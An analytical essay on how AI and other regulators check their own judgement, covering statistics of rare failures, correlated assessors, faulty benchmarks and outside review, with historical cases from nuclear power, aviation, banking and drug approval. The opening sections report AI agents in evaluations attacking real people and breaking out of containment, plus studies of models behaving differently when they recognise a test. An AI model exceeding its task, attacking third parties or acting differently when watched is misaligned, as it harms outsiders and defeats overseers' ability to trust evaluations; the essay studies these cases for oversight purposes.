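AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations in response. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, it had made the three changes it promised in August:

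- It controls internet access more tightly, and staff must justify giving a model access instead of allowing it by default.
- It monitors evaluations as they run, so that it can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and checks that the model can solve the task as intended.

AISI can also study some of this behaviour in simulations, without putting anyone at risk. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

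However, simulations make the results harder to interpret. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the July test with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express reports in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) that the model attacked just as often when the researchers rewrote its notes to make clear that the target was a real person.

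An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model will hold back once it knows a target is real. It also can't dismiss an attack in a simulation just because the model claimed to know that nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence that the model is unsafe.

### Who investigates the watchdog

After its accident, AISI had to judge its own conduct. In its first report, it was frank about the decisions on internet access and monitoring, so an institute can evidently cause an accident and still describe it fairly honestly. But AISI also called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and said that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour. A regulator would probably be unimpressed if a company wrote that about its own accident.

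In October, AISI (2026) examined the model's part in the incident, and Anthropic published a separate analysis the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls AISI's report independent. The report was independent of Anthropic, which built the model, but AISI was reporting on a test it had run itself.

AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR, the non-profit that investigated OpenAI's agents, review the incident. AISI's list of publications in mid-November 2026 included no such review, and none seems to have appeared elsewhere. For now, the fullest public accounts come from the two organisations with the most reason to care how the incident looks.

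The accident could also have made AISI more lenient, since it needs the companies' goodwill to get access to their models. There's little sign of that so far. Its reports on GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 were both unflattering to the developers.

### Similar accidents at companies and outside evaluators

AISI could not have removed the danger by handing its tests to someone else, since AI companies and the firms that test for them had similar accidents in 2026.

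| Accident | Who built the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack real people and organisations | AISI | AISI allowed access on purpose |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI | They exploited an unknown flaw in software that should have contained them |
| An OpenAI model breaks into a real website | Irregular | The test environment should have been isolated but wasn't |
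| Four incidents with Anthropic's models | A single outside partner | A set-up error left the tests connected |

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for their developers. In its test of the OpenAI model, a target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to a single problem in one test scenario. Irregular fixed the problem and told the affected parties.

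Relying on a few specialist firms means that one firm's mistake can affect several developers' tests. AISI has also done research with Irregular, so hiring outsiders could still have left the British government with the same weaknesses as the companies.

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions wrongly described a simulation without internet access. The company used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. METR reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

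It's hard to tell from these figures who is most careful. Ten of AISI's 122 runs went wrong, whereas Anthropic at first found only three cases in more than 141,000 runs. But AISI's runs came from one exercise in which every agent had open internet access, while Anthropic's came from many cybersecurity tests, most of which probably gave the models no way to reach a real target.

OpenAI has responded by cutting its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. They now use a large store of saved web pages instead, as *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes. It also uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the system, so that it can find weaknesses first.

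Outside research has one advantage after an accident. If a contractor's test harms someone, the regulator can investigate the contractor, whereas AISI had to begin by investigating itself.

### Outside approval for dangerous tests

A regulator could get some of that advantage while still running its own tests if someone else had to approve the dangerous ones. For now, the organisation that runs an AI test usually decides whether the test is safe enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, but its own advisory group and a board committee oversee these reviews. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, also addresses its advice mainly to the senior leaders who authorise an organisation's tests. It warns them not to rely only on written instructions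 to a model or on the model's built-in safeguards.

Britain faced a similar problem with animal diseases. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright that a publicly funded research institute shared with a vaccine company. The government department that licensed and inspected the site was also a major customer of the institute. After an official review, the Health and Safety Executive, which had no such stake in the research, took over the inspections.

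An AI version could cover any test that combines live internet access with disabled safeguards. AISI might have to explain to the NCSC, for example, why agents that only needed to download tools should have access to the whole internet. This would cause some delay, and the approvers would need to understand the tests well enough to question them. They might still have allowed the July test, since so many evaluators worked the same way. An approval should therefore expire when a more capable model arrives, so that someone has to decide again.

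A few years of records would show whether this helps, if they covered how often the approvers refused or changed a test and how many approved tests still went wrong. The most useful record for detecting bias would be how often a regulator publishes research that casts doubt on its own earlier approvals, and what happens to the careers of the staff who produce it.

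## Why a regulator can be wrong without knowing it

Even an honest regulator that publishes every awkward result can be wrong for decades, so it needs some way to discover its mistakes. The obvious way, waiting to see whether the products it approved cause harm, works badly when accidents are rare.

### How little a clean record proves

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a formula for judging a run of operations without complications. If something hasn't happened in *n* attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a higher rate would make a clean record unlikely. A surgeon with 300 trouble-free operations can therefore be 95% confident that the complication rate is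 below 1%.

Checking the safety of nuclear reactors from the accident record alone would take impractically long. The NRC uses a benchmark of one accident with serious fuel damage per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). To support that figure this way, the NRC would need about 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, which would take 100 reactors 300 years. Even a fleet that exactly met the benchmark would probably fail this test, because it would have three such accidents on average in that time.

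Engineers therefore calculate the accident rate from the ways a plant might fail. These calculations are uncertain too, but Callan told the commissioners in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (1997) that in practice the NRC's staff had not stated how confident they were when they applied the agency's safety goals.

In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) counted four core melts at power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011, or about one per 3,700 reactor-years. Because there were so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. The NRC's benchmark falls inside that range, but the figure of one in 20,000 from its 1975 study of American reactors doesn't. This doesn't prove the study wrong, since only one of the four accidents happened in the US.

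Experts also disagree about what to count. Rose and Sweeting treated the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because one tsunami caused them all. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, gives 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300 reactor-years. It can also take time to find out that a core has melted. Months after the Three Mile Island accident, people still assumed that the core hadn't melted, when about half of it had, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*.

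An AI regulator would have far less evidence. Suppose it has cleared 20 models and none has caused a disaster. The exact version of the formula, which is better for small numbers, gives an upper limit of about 14%, so as many as one in seven of its clearances could be wrong. The next model will also be more capable than the previous 20, so their record is a poor guide to its safety.

### When tests resemble one another

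A regulator can collect a longer record by running thousands of tests before approval, but the 3/*n* formula assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand near-copies of one test may reveal little more than the original. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, applied this point to a nuclear plant's protection system. They found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic", because software may pass a long series of tests even when its true failure rate is unacceptably high.

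A perfect test score can be a reason for doubt. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which more successes reduce an assessor's confidence, and others in which a few failures help restore it. Developers may also have tuned the system to pass, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) accounts for.

The formula can also make a regulator too cautious. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each has started 300 times without failing. The formula gives an upper limit of 1% for each pump's chance of failing to start. If the pumps fail independently, multiplying the two limits gives a one in 10,000 chance that both fail. But two pumps that each failed 1% of the time would have only a 0.25% chance of producing two clean records, so the combined limit is much stricter than the 5% standard the regulator chose.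 *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this problem, which could lead a regulator to reject a sound design.

A regulator can learn in stages, as aviation shows. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that a new type of aircraft might make about 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights in service. The test flights can't support confidence in all those later flights, but they may support enough confidence to fly a small fleet for the first six months. If those months go well, they provide the evidence for a larger fleet. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many people may use a new model at first, but it would need the legal power to enforce that limit.

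### What happens after a refusal

A regulator that waits for accidents to reveal its mistakes can only find the unsafe products it cleared. If a regulator refuses a safe product, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out that the refusal was a mistake.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) shows that the best policy for such a bank is to keep lending until its estimate of the repayment rate falls below a threshold. Once it stops, it gets no new data, so if the early borrowers were unusually bad, it will never find out. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that decisions can also change how people behave. After one refusal, companies might stop proposing similar designs, which would leave the regulator with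 even less evidence.

According to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, approving a harmful drug is a "self-correcting" mistake because the victims are identifiable. People who would have benefited from a refused drug usually don't know it, so officials hear few complaints about refusals. Free-market critics of the FDA argue that this imbalance makes the agency too strict.

The critics are right that the feedback is lopsided, and research on regulators has the same problem. Carpenter and Ting's theory covers both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections by the FDA, but the two measures they used to test it on real approvals covered only wrongful approvals.

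However, "self-correcting" is too optimistic, because the correction comes only after people have been hurt and someone has traced the harm to the product. Tracing it may be especially hard with AI. If a criminal uses a model to help plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model was used, or that one was used at all.

A regulator can learn something about its false alarms from other countries. If a foreign agency approves a product that the regulator refused, and years of use go well, the refusal starts to look like a mistake. Countries that all follow one agency's decisions lose this source of evidence.

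### When two assessors miss the same flaw

Since regulators learn so slowly from accidents, they rely heavily on second opinions. Suppose a company's engineers and the regulator's engineers each miss 10% of dangerous flaws. If their misses are independent, only 1% of these flaws get past both groups.

But assessors with similar training and tools tend to miss the same things. If each misses a share *p* of flaws, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, this gives:

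| Correlation (ρ) | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second assessor misses more than half of the flaws that the first one missed. The regulator would do slightly better with a much less skilled assessor who missed half of all flaws but whose misses were independent of the first assessor's, because the two would then both miss only 5% of flaws. When choosing whom to hire or consult, a regulator should therefore consider how candidates work as well as how good they are.

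Nuclear safety studies are an example of how a whole field can share an error. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) explains that these studies usually consider one reactor at a time and largely treat the plant as a closed system. Licensing authorities reviewed the results thoroughly and accepted accident rates of one per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. At Fukushima, one tsunami then wrecked three reactors at the same site. A reviewer could have checked every step of a single-reactor study, found no mistakes in the arithmetic, and still missed the risk of one event damaging several reactors.

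Sornette and colleagues compared the accepted accident rates with the historical record. Even the highest rate implied about one serious core accident worldwide by 2011, but three to five had occurred, depending on how one counts Fukushima. They warn that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions.

AI evaluators may have the same problem. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping*, an opinion piece by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, complains that evaluation groups share so many staff and friends with AI companies that they will "test for the same things". It points out that senior people at METR and AISI used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. One commenter replied that expertise is scarce and that critics should point to particular bad decisions, not people's connections.

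The piece doesn't identify a flaw that both the evaluators and the companies missed, but AISI's accident in July 2026 is close to an example. Many evaluators had thought it acceptable to give models open internet access during hacking tests, so comparing itself with its peers would have reassured AISI.

### Faulty AI tests

Two assessors can also make the same mistake because they use the same faulty test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems that human developers had checked, was for a time one of the most popular measures of AI ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had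 been trained on some of the problems.

A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, and training on the test's problems makes a model look stronger. If a regulator used a test with these faults to measure a dangerous ability, it could falsely clear one model and raise a false alarm about another.

FrontierMath is a test set of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 its maintainer, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The update dealt with errors in 42% of all problems. By then, people had been quoting FrontierMath scores for well over a year.

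A test can also be sound but too easy. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks to test with. A regulator could then tell that a model had passed 16 hours, but not whether it had reached 20 hours or 200.

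AISI had similar trouble with its hacking tests. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could handle doubled every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat even that trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that these two models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, and that AISI could not have measured them reliably without limiting how much text they could process.

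Some tests also make models look worse than they are. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI researchers criticised many studies of whether models secretly pursue their own aims. They said too many relied on anecdotes or had no control condition, and compared the studies to 1970s claims that apes had learned sign language. They added that some studies were well designed and that the risk was worth taking seriously.

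Even before these problems came to light, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was too young for evaluators to certify a model as safe. It also said it was an open question how fully tests can reveal a model's capabilities.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it. Pumps and pills don't do this, though companies sometimes do.

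*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether the models respected warnings they came across while working. All six did worse when they suspected a test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect the opposite, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test runs and in 5–24% of the real cases.

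How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised a test. Models that correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that took it to be about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warnings as a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that it was a test, the results did not change significantly, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved them substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between tests and real cases was approximate.

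In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the share barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

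The effect varies a lot between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied, and another in which openly mentioning the test had little effect on behaviour. A regulator therefore can't correct for the problem by adding a fixed margin to every score, since it may not know whether a particular model's score is too high or too low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

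### Whether checking ever ends

Researchers have responded by measuring how well models recognise tests, but these measurements have faults too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model used to produce the examples of ordinary use accounted for about 11% of the variation in the measurements and could change which models ranked highest. Prompts that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

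If a regulator must check the company because the company might be wrong, someone must check the regulator for the same reason, and then someone must check that person. This looks like the start of an endless chain. The chain can't support a decision unless it stops somewhere, but wherever it stops, the last judgement seems to go unverified.

The usual reply is that a checker doesn't have to be more reliable than the person being checked, as long as the two make different mistakes. If each checker independently misses 10% of flaws, two together miss 1%, three 0.1% and four 0.01%. The regulator can stop when the few remaining flaws no longer justify another check.

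The reply fails if the checkers share a blind spot. Suppose the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example arises because the standard methods cannot detect about 5.3% of flaws, and each checker using them misses 5% of the others at random. Two checkers together then miss 5.5% of flaws. A third using the same methods would lower this to about 5.3%, and a hundred more would hardly change it. But if the third checker instead used quite different methods, and independently missed half of all flaws, the three together would miss only 2.75%.

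Someone still has to judge whether the methods really are different, and that judgement could be wrong too. But this is often easier to judge than whether the product is safe. For example, anyone could see that the NRC's test rig for the AP600 reactor was much larger than Westinghouse's. Regulators can also measure shared blind spots by planting known flaws and seeing who misses them.

Li and colleagues' study also supports the reply. They found the faults in earlier measurements by varying the models and prompts, without a perfect measure for comparison. They may still have missed faults, particularly any that affected every version they tried. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. So a regulator can reasonably stop checking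 before it is certain, but only if it has looked for errors in ways that don't all depend on the same assumption.

### What a research monopoly would change

A research monopoly would make such variety much harder to get. The proposed international consortium would be the only builder of advanced AI and hold nearly all the knowledge needed to test it. Its reviewers would probably learn the same methods from the same colleagues and use the same test sets, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Even rival teams inside it would share an employer and probably many assumptions.

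The consortium would also be less likely to discover its false alarms. If it abandoned a safe line of research, no other country could legally pursue it and show the decision was wrong.

A regulator that does all its own critical research faces a milder version of this problem. Companies still know their products and can challenge its results, but perhaps nobody else will have run a comparable experiment. AISI has argued for having many groups work on evaluation "from multiple angles and perspectives", even though it has one of the largest teams.

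However, having many organisations doesn't guarantee variety. Ten evaluators who use the same faulty test set will all repeat its errors. Even two teams in one agency may catch each other's mistakes if they work from different data and don't see each other's results until both have finished.

A consortium could also keep its monopoly on building advanced AI but let each member state test the systems with its own evaluators, who would have full access and could choose their own methods. The drawback is that more people would learn the dangerous details the consortium is supposed to keep secret.

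## How agencies have their judgement reviewed from outside and challenged from within

Rival teams can correct a regulator's mistakes only if the regulator listens to them. Older agencies have tried standing committees of experts, one-off reviews, visits from foreign regulators, staff who validate models, and formal procedures for employees who think their managers are wrong.

Four features affect how useful such a check can be:

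- who appoints the reviewers, because an agency may prefer people who already agree with it;
- whether they see the raw data and models, since a summary can leave out the mistake;
- whether the agency has to answer them;
- whether they report before the decision, when changing it is still fairly cheap.

### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of reactor experts, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that there wasn't enough evidence to be sure a new type of reactor planned near Detroit would be safe for the public. The agency withheld the letter and allowed construction. In response, Congress wrote the committee into law a year later and made its reports on licence applications public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant.

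The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commissioners who run the agency appoint the committee's members, but it is independent of the staff and reports directly to the commissioners, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Most of the committee's meetings are open, and anyone can ask to speak.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards starts reviewing a new reactor soon after the NRC accepts the application, without waiting for the staff's verdict, according to its *Lessons Learned from ACRS Reviews of New Reactor Applications* (2026). It decides for itself which features are novel, and follows the staff's audits and questions to the company. The staff check the application chapter by chapter against the rules, while the committee begins with what any reactor must do (control the chain reaction, remove heat and contain radioactive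 material) and works down to the equipment that does it. Because the two use different methods, they are less likely to miss the same flaw.

In the same letter, the committee warned that some companies were changing or deleting basic design criteria without enough technical justification, which could make an accident more likely. One member, Robert Martin, added personal comments on how companies ruled out rare events before adding up a reactor's total risk. Including a member's own comments is an improvement on 1972, when the committee wanted the public to hear from it only through consensus reports.

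The committee has also reviewed the NRC's own research. It sent its first report, summarised in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program*, in December 1977 because Congress required one. More recent reviews have mostly examined whether the NRC was doing the right research, and less whether the results were correct. In the committee's *Biennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* (2021), members were broadly satisfied. They wanted fixed end dates for some data-gathering projects, and worried about the loss of the Halden test reactor in Norway, which had supplied data on how fuel behaves inside a working reactor. They also suggested reporting every three years instead of every two.

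In March 2025 the committee sent the NRC a review of 11 research projects. The NRC had to reply, but it didn't commit to any particular change. In *Triennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program*, Tappert (2025), the research office's acting director, thanked the committee for a "valued, independent perspective" and promised to reflect on its advice.

### The cut to the committee's role

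About three weeks after that reply, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It also required the NRC to reduce the committee to the legal minimum and focus it on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy", as quoted in the Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300*. By January 2026 the committee had subcommittees for new reactors, safety standards and plant operations, but none for research, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026).

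On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that would end the three-yearly research reviews, as described in The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*. The commissioners could still ask for a review of the agency's research, but would not have to. The committee would also lose its authority to recommend new rules and get a response within 90 days, and the commissioners would no longer have to send it applications to renew a plant's licence. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

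The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the rule directs the committee's expertise to the issues that need it and helps the agency decide on time, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's own chairman also spoke in favour of it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023), a group that advocates new nuclear energy, had recommended a similar focus two years before the order. The committee can probably spend less time on the tenth copy of a reactor it already knows well.

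Democrats objected to a bill that would limit the committee's reviews (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*). The House has since passed a bill that would write the order's instructions on the committee into law, and the Senate has not yet acted. The financial benefit looks small, since the NRC expects the rule to save less than $400,000 a year, under 1% of what its research office was spending on outside contracts a decade ago.

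Someone also has to decide what counts as novel. The Clean Air Task Force suggests the NRC's most senior staff official recommend topics after consulting the committee. But outside reviewers may be most valuable when they find a problem in something the staff considered routine, and that is harder if the staff help choose the questions.

Other checks on the NRC are weakening too. Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, notes that the agency no longer publishes the commissioners' votes on draft rules. The White House has proposed cutting funds for the NRC's inspector general by 24.2%, and the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months while hiring 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the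 president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Commissioners who fear for their jobs may be less willing to appoint people who will criticise the agency.

### The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first thorough attempt to calculate how often reactors would have serious accidents. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, listed the ways an accident might begin, then estimated how often each would happen and the chance that each safety system would then fail. Multiplying these figures gave the frequency of each type of accident. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, the fuel overheats in this way once in 100,000 years.

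This calculation is harder when two systems might fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two pumps fails one time in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million, but if one cause always disables both, they fail together one time in 1,000. When the team didn't know how closely such failures were linked, it often took the geometric mean of the two extremes, which here is about one in 32,000, although no measurement supported that estimate.

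The study's summary for the public compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. Critics in Congress pressed for an outside check, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In September 1978, the group reported that it liked the general method and wanted the NRC to use it more. However, it couldn't tell whether the accident estimates were too high or too low, and concluded that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. It also thought the summary described the study poorly and the study team had not dealt properly with earlier reviewers' comments.

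In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Few agencies have withdrawn support for their own research so publicly. The NRC had chosen the reviewers itself and did not have to accept their findings, but Congress was watching and the report was public.

The review also came too late for the NRC to change its priorities before the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had found that small leaks, minor disturbances and operators' mistakes accounted for much of the danger, but Lewis's group complained that the NRC's research and rules didn't reflect this. In March 1979, six months after the group reported, a valve stuck open at the plant, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. If the NRC had arranged the review before publishing the study, it would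 have had more than three years to make changes. The group's advice to learn more from minor events later led the NRC to study them systematically as possible precursors of accidents.

### The 2007 mission to Japan

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of senior regulators to review another country's nuclear regulator. The host government invites them, assesses itself first and answers their questions. The team then compares the country's laws and practices with international standards. It can recommend improvements but can't order them.

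Such a team visited Japan in June 2007. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team considered it effectively independent and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The team also recommended clarifying how the agency's role differed from that of a separate safety commission, and suggested a more systematic approach to accidents worse than those the plants were designed for.

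In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high overwhelmed the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of less than six metres. A parliamentary investigation concluded in 2012 that the regulator had lacked independence and been too close to the companies it supervised. Japan then replaced it with a new authority outside the industry ministry.

The visitors had noticed some of the right problems, including the regulator's position in government and weak planning for extreme accidents, but treated them mildly. They had only a few days and relied heavily on what their hosts told them. The host government could also decide how quickly to act, and no follow-up mission took place before the accident.

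The team probably couldn't have discovered the tsunami risk, because it was reviewing the regulator and didn't recalculate the hazards at each plant. In 2008, after the visit, TEPCO estimated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but it gave the regulator that estimate only four days before the disaster. A favourable report on how a regulator works is therefore weak evidence that its safety judgements are correct.

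### The FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX

After the first 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the flight-control software pushed the nose down. In early December, its own engineers estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it.

The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, expecting that the warning to pilots would control the risk in the meantime. In March 2019 a second aircraft crashed, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so.

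Spreading the predicted accidents over time makes the decision look less strange. The estimate of 15 accidents covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, that would mean about one accident per 9,600 aircraft-years. Airlines had roughly 300 of the aircraft in service between the two crashes, so the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another accident in those four and a half months, even without the warning to pilots. The second crash could have been bad luck, but it is more likely that the estimate was too low, probably because the engineers expected too much of pilots facing several alarms at once.

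FAA officials reviewed the analysis internally before deciding. The public learned about it only at a congressional hearing in December 2019. An outside reviewer who had seen it a year earlier might have asked how the result would change if pilots coped half as well as the FAA assumed, or why the agency would accept even one more crash from a known fault.

Congress ordered a review of the method in 2020, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published one in 2022. The reviewers wanted the FAA to state the uncertainty in its estimates, take better account of human behaviour and software, and have independent experts check its analyses. These changes could help with the next faulty aircraft, but the reviewers proposed them more than three years after the decision that prompted the review.

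### How the Federal Reserve checks its stress-test models

The Federal Reserve has a more elaborate system. Each year it calculates how much large American banks would lose in an imaginary recession, using its own models and detailed data from the banks. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold, so an error could leave a bank too weak to survive a crisis or force a sound bank to lend less than it safely could.

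Three groups check the models:

- The Fed has validation staff who don't build the models. They examine the data, the assumptions and the computer code, and can require the developers to correct problems.
- Since 2012 a council of outside academics, chosen by the Fed, has advised it on how well this validation works.
- Government watchdogs audit the whole arrangement. The Fed's inspector general reported on the validation programme in 2015, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviewed the stress tests in 2016.

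The validators have the best access, but they work for the organisation whose models they criticise. The council is less dependent on the Fed, although the Fed appoints it and can ignore its advice. The watchdogs are the most independent, and the Fed answers their recommendations publicly. The GAO found that the Fed had good procedures for checking individual models but had not properly assessed the risk of error in all of them together. Small mistakes can add up because one model's output feeds into another.

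The GAO also told the Fed to consider whether one severe scenario was enough. In its 2022 test, the Fed assumed a deep recession in which interest rates fell close to zero. Instead, rates rose quickly, which reduced the value of the bonds that many banks held, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The bank wasn't due to take its first stress test until 2024, but even a perfectly accurate model would have been little help with a scenario in which rates moved the wrong way. Model validators usually check how well a model does its assigned task, so somebody else has to check whether that task is the right one.

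For years the Fed published descriptions of its stress-test models but kept many details secret. Banks complained that secret models were effectively setting their capital requirements, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the full models and let the public comment on them and on the yearly scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to keep the existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 while it considered the comments.

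Publishing the models lets thousands of people look for mistakes, including the banks' own modellers, who know their loans better than the Fed does. The Fed also has to respond to significant comments before it makes a final rule. But Michael Barr, a Fed governor who voted against the proposal, warned that it would weaken the tests. If a bank knows that the model underestimates the risk of one type of loan, it can make more of those loans without having to hold more capital. If other banks do the same, the model's error would become a weakness of the whole banking system.

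Comments are also likely to be one-sided, because banks have good reason to report errors that raise their capital requirements but little reason to mention those that lower them. The Fed would therefore still need its validators and outside academics to look for mistakes in the banks' favour.

An AI regulator faces a similar choice, because a developer could train its model on a published set of test questions. The regulator could publish how it chooses and scores questions, but show the questions only to a few outside reviewers. That would keep the test useful, though most outsiders could not check it for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified.

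### The vote on aducanumab

The FDA often asks a committee of outside doctors and scientists about a drug before deciding whether to approve it. The FDA appoints the members and writes the questions. The members receive documents from the agency and the company, hear presentations, and vote in public. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but it usually does. Between 2008 and 2015 it departed from about a fifth of its committees' recommendations, mostly by being stricter.

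In November 2020 one of these committees considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two nearly identical trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. It then analysed more of the data and found that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but the agency's statistician strongly disagreed.

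The FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

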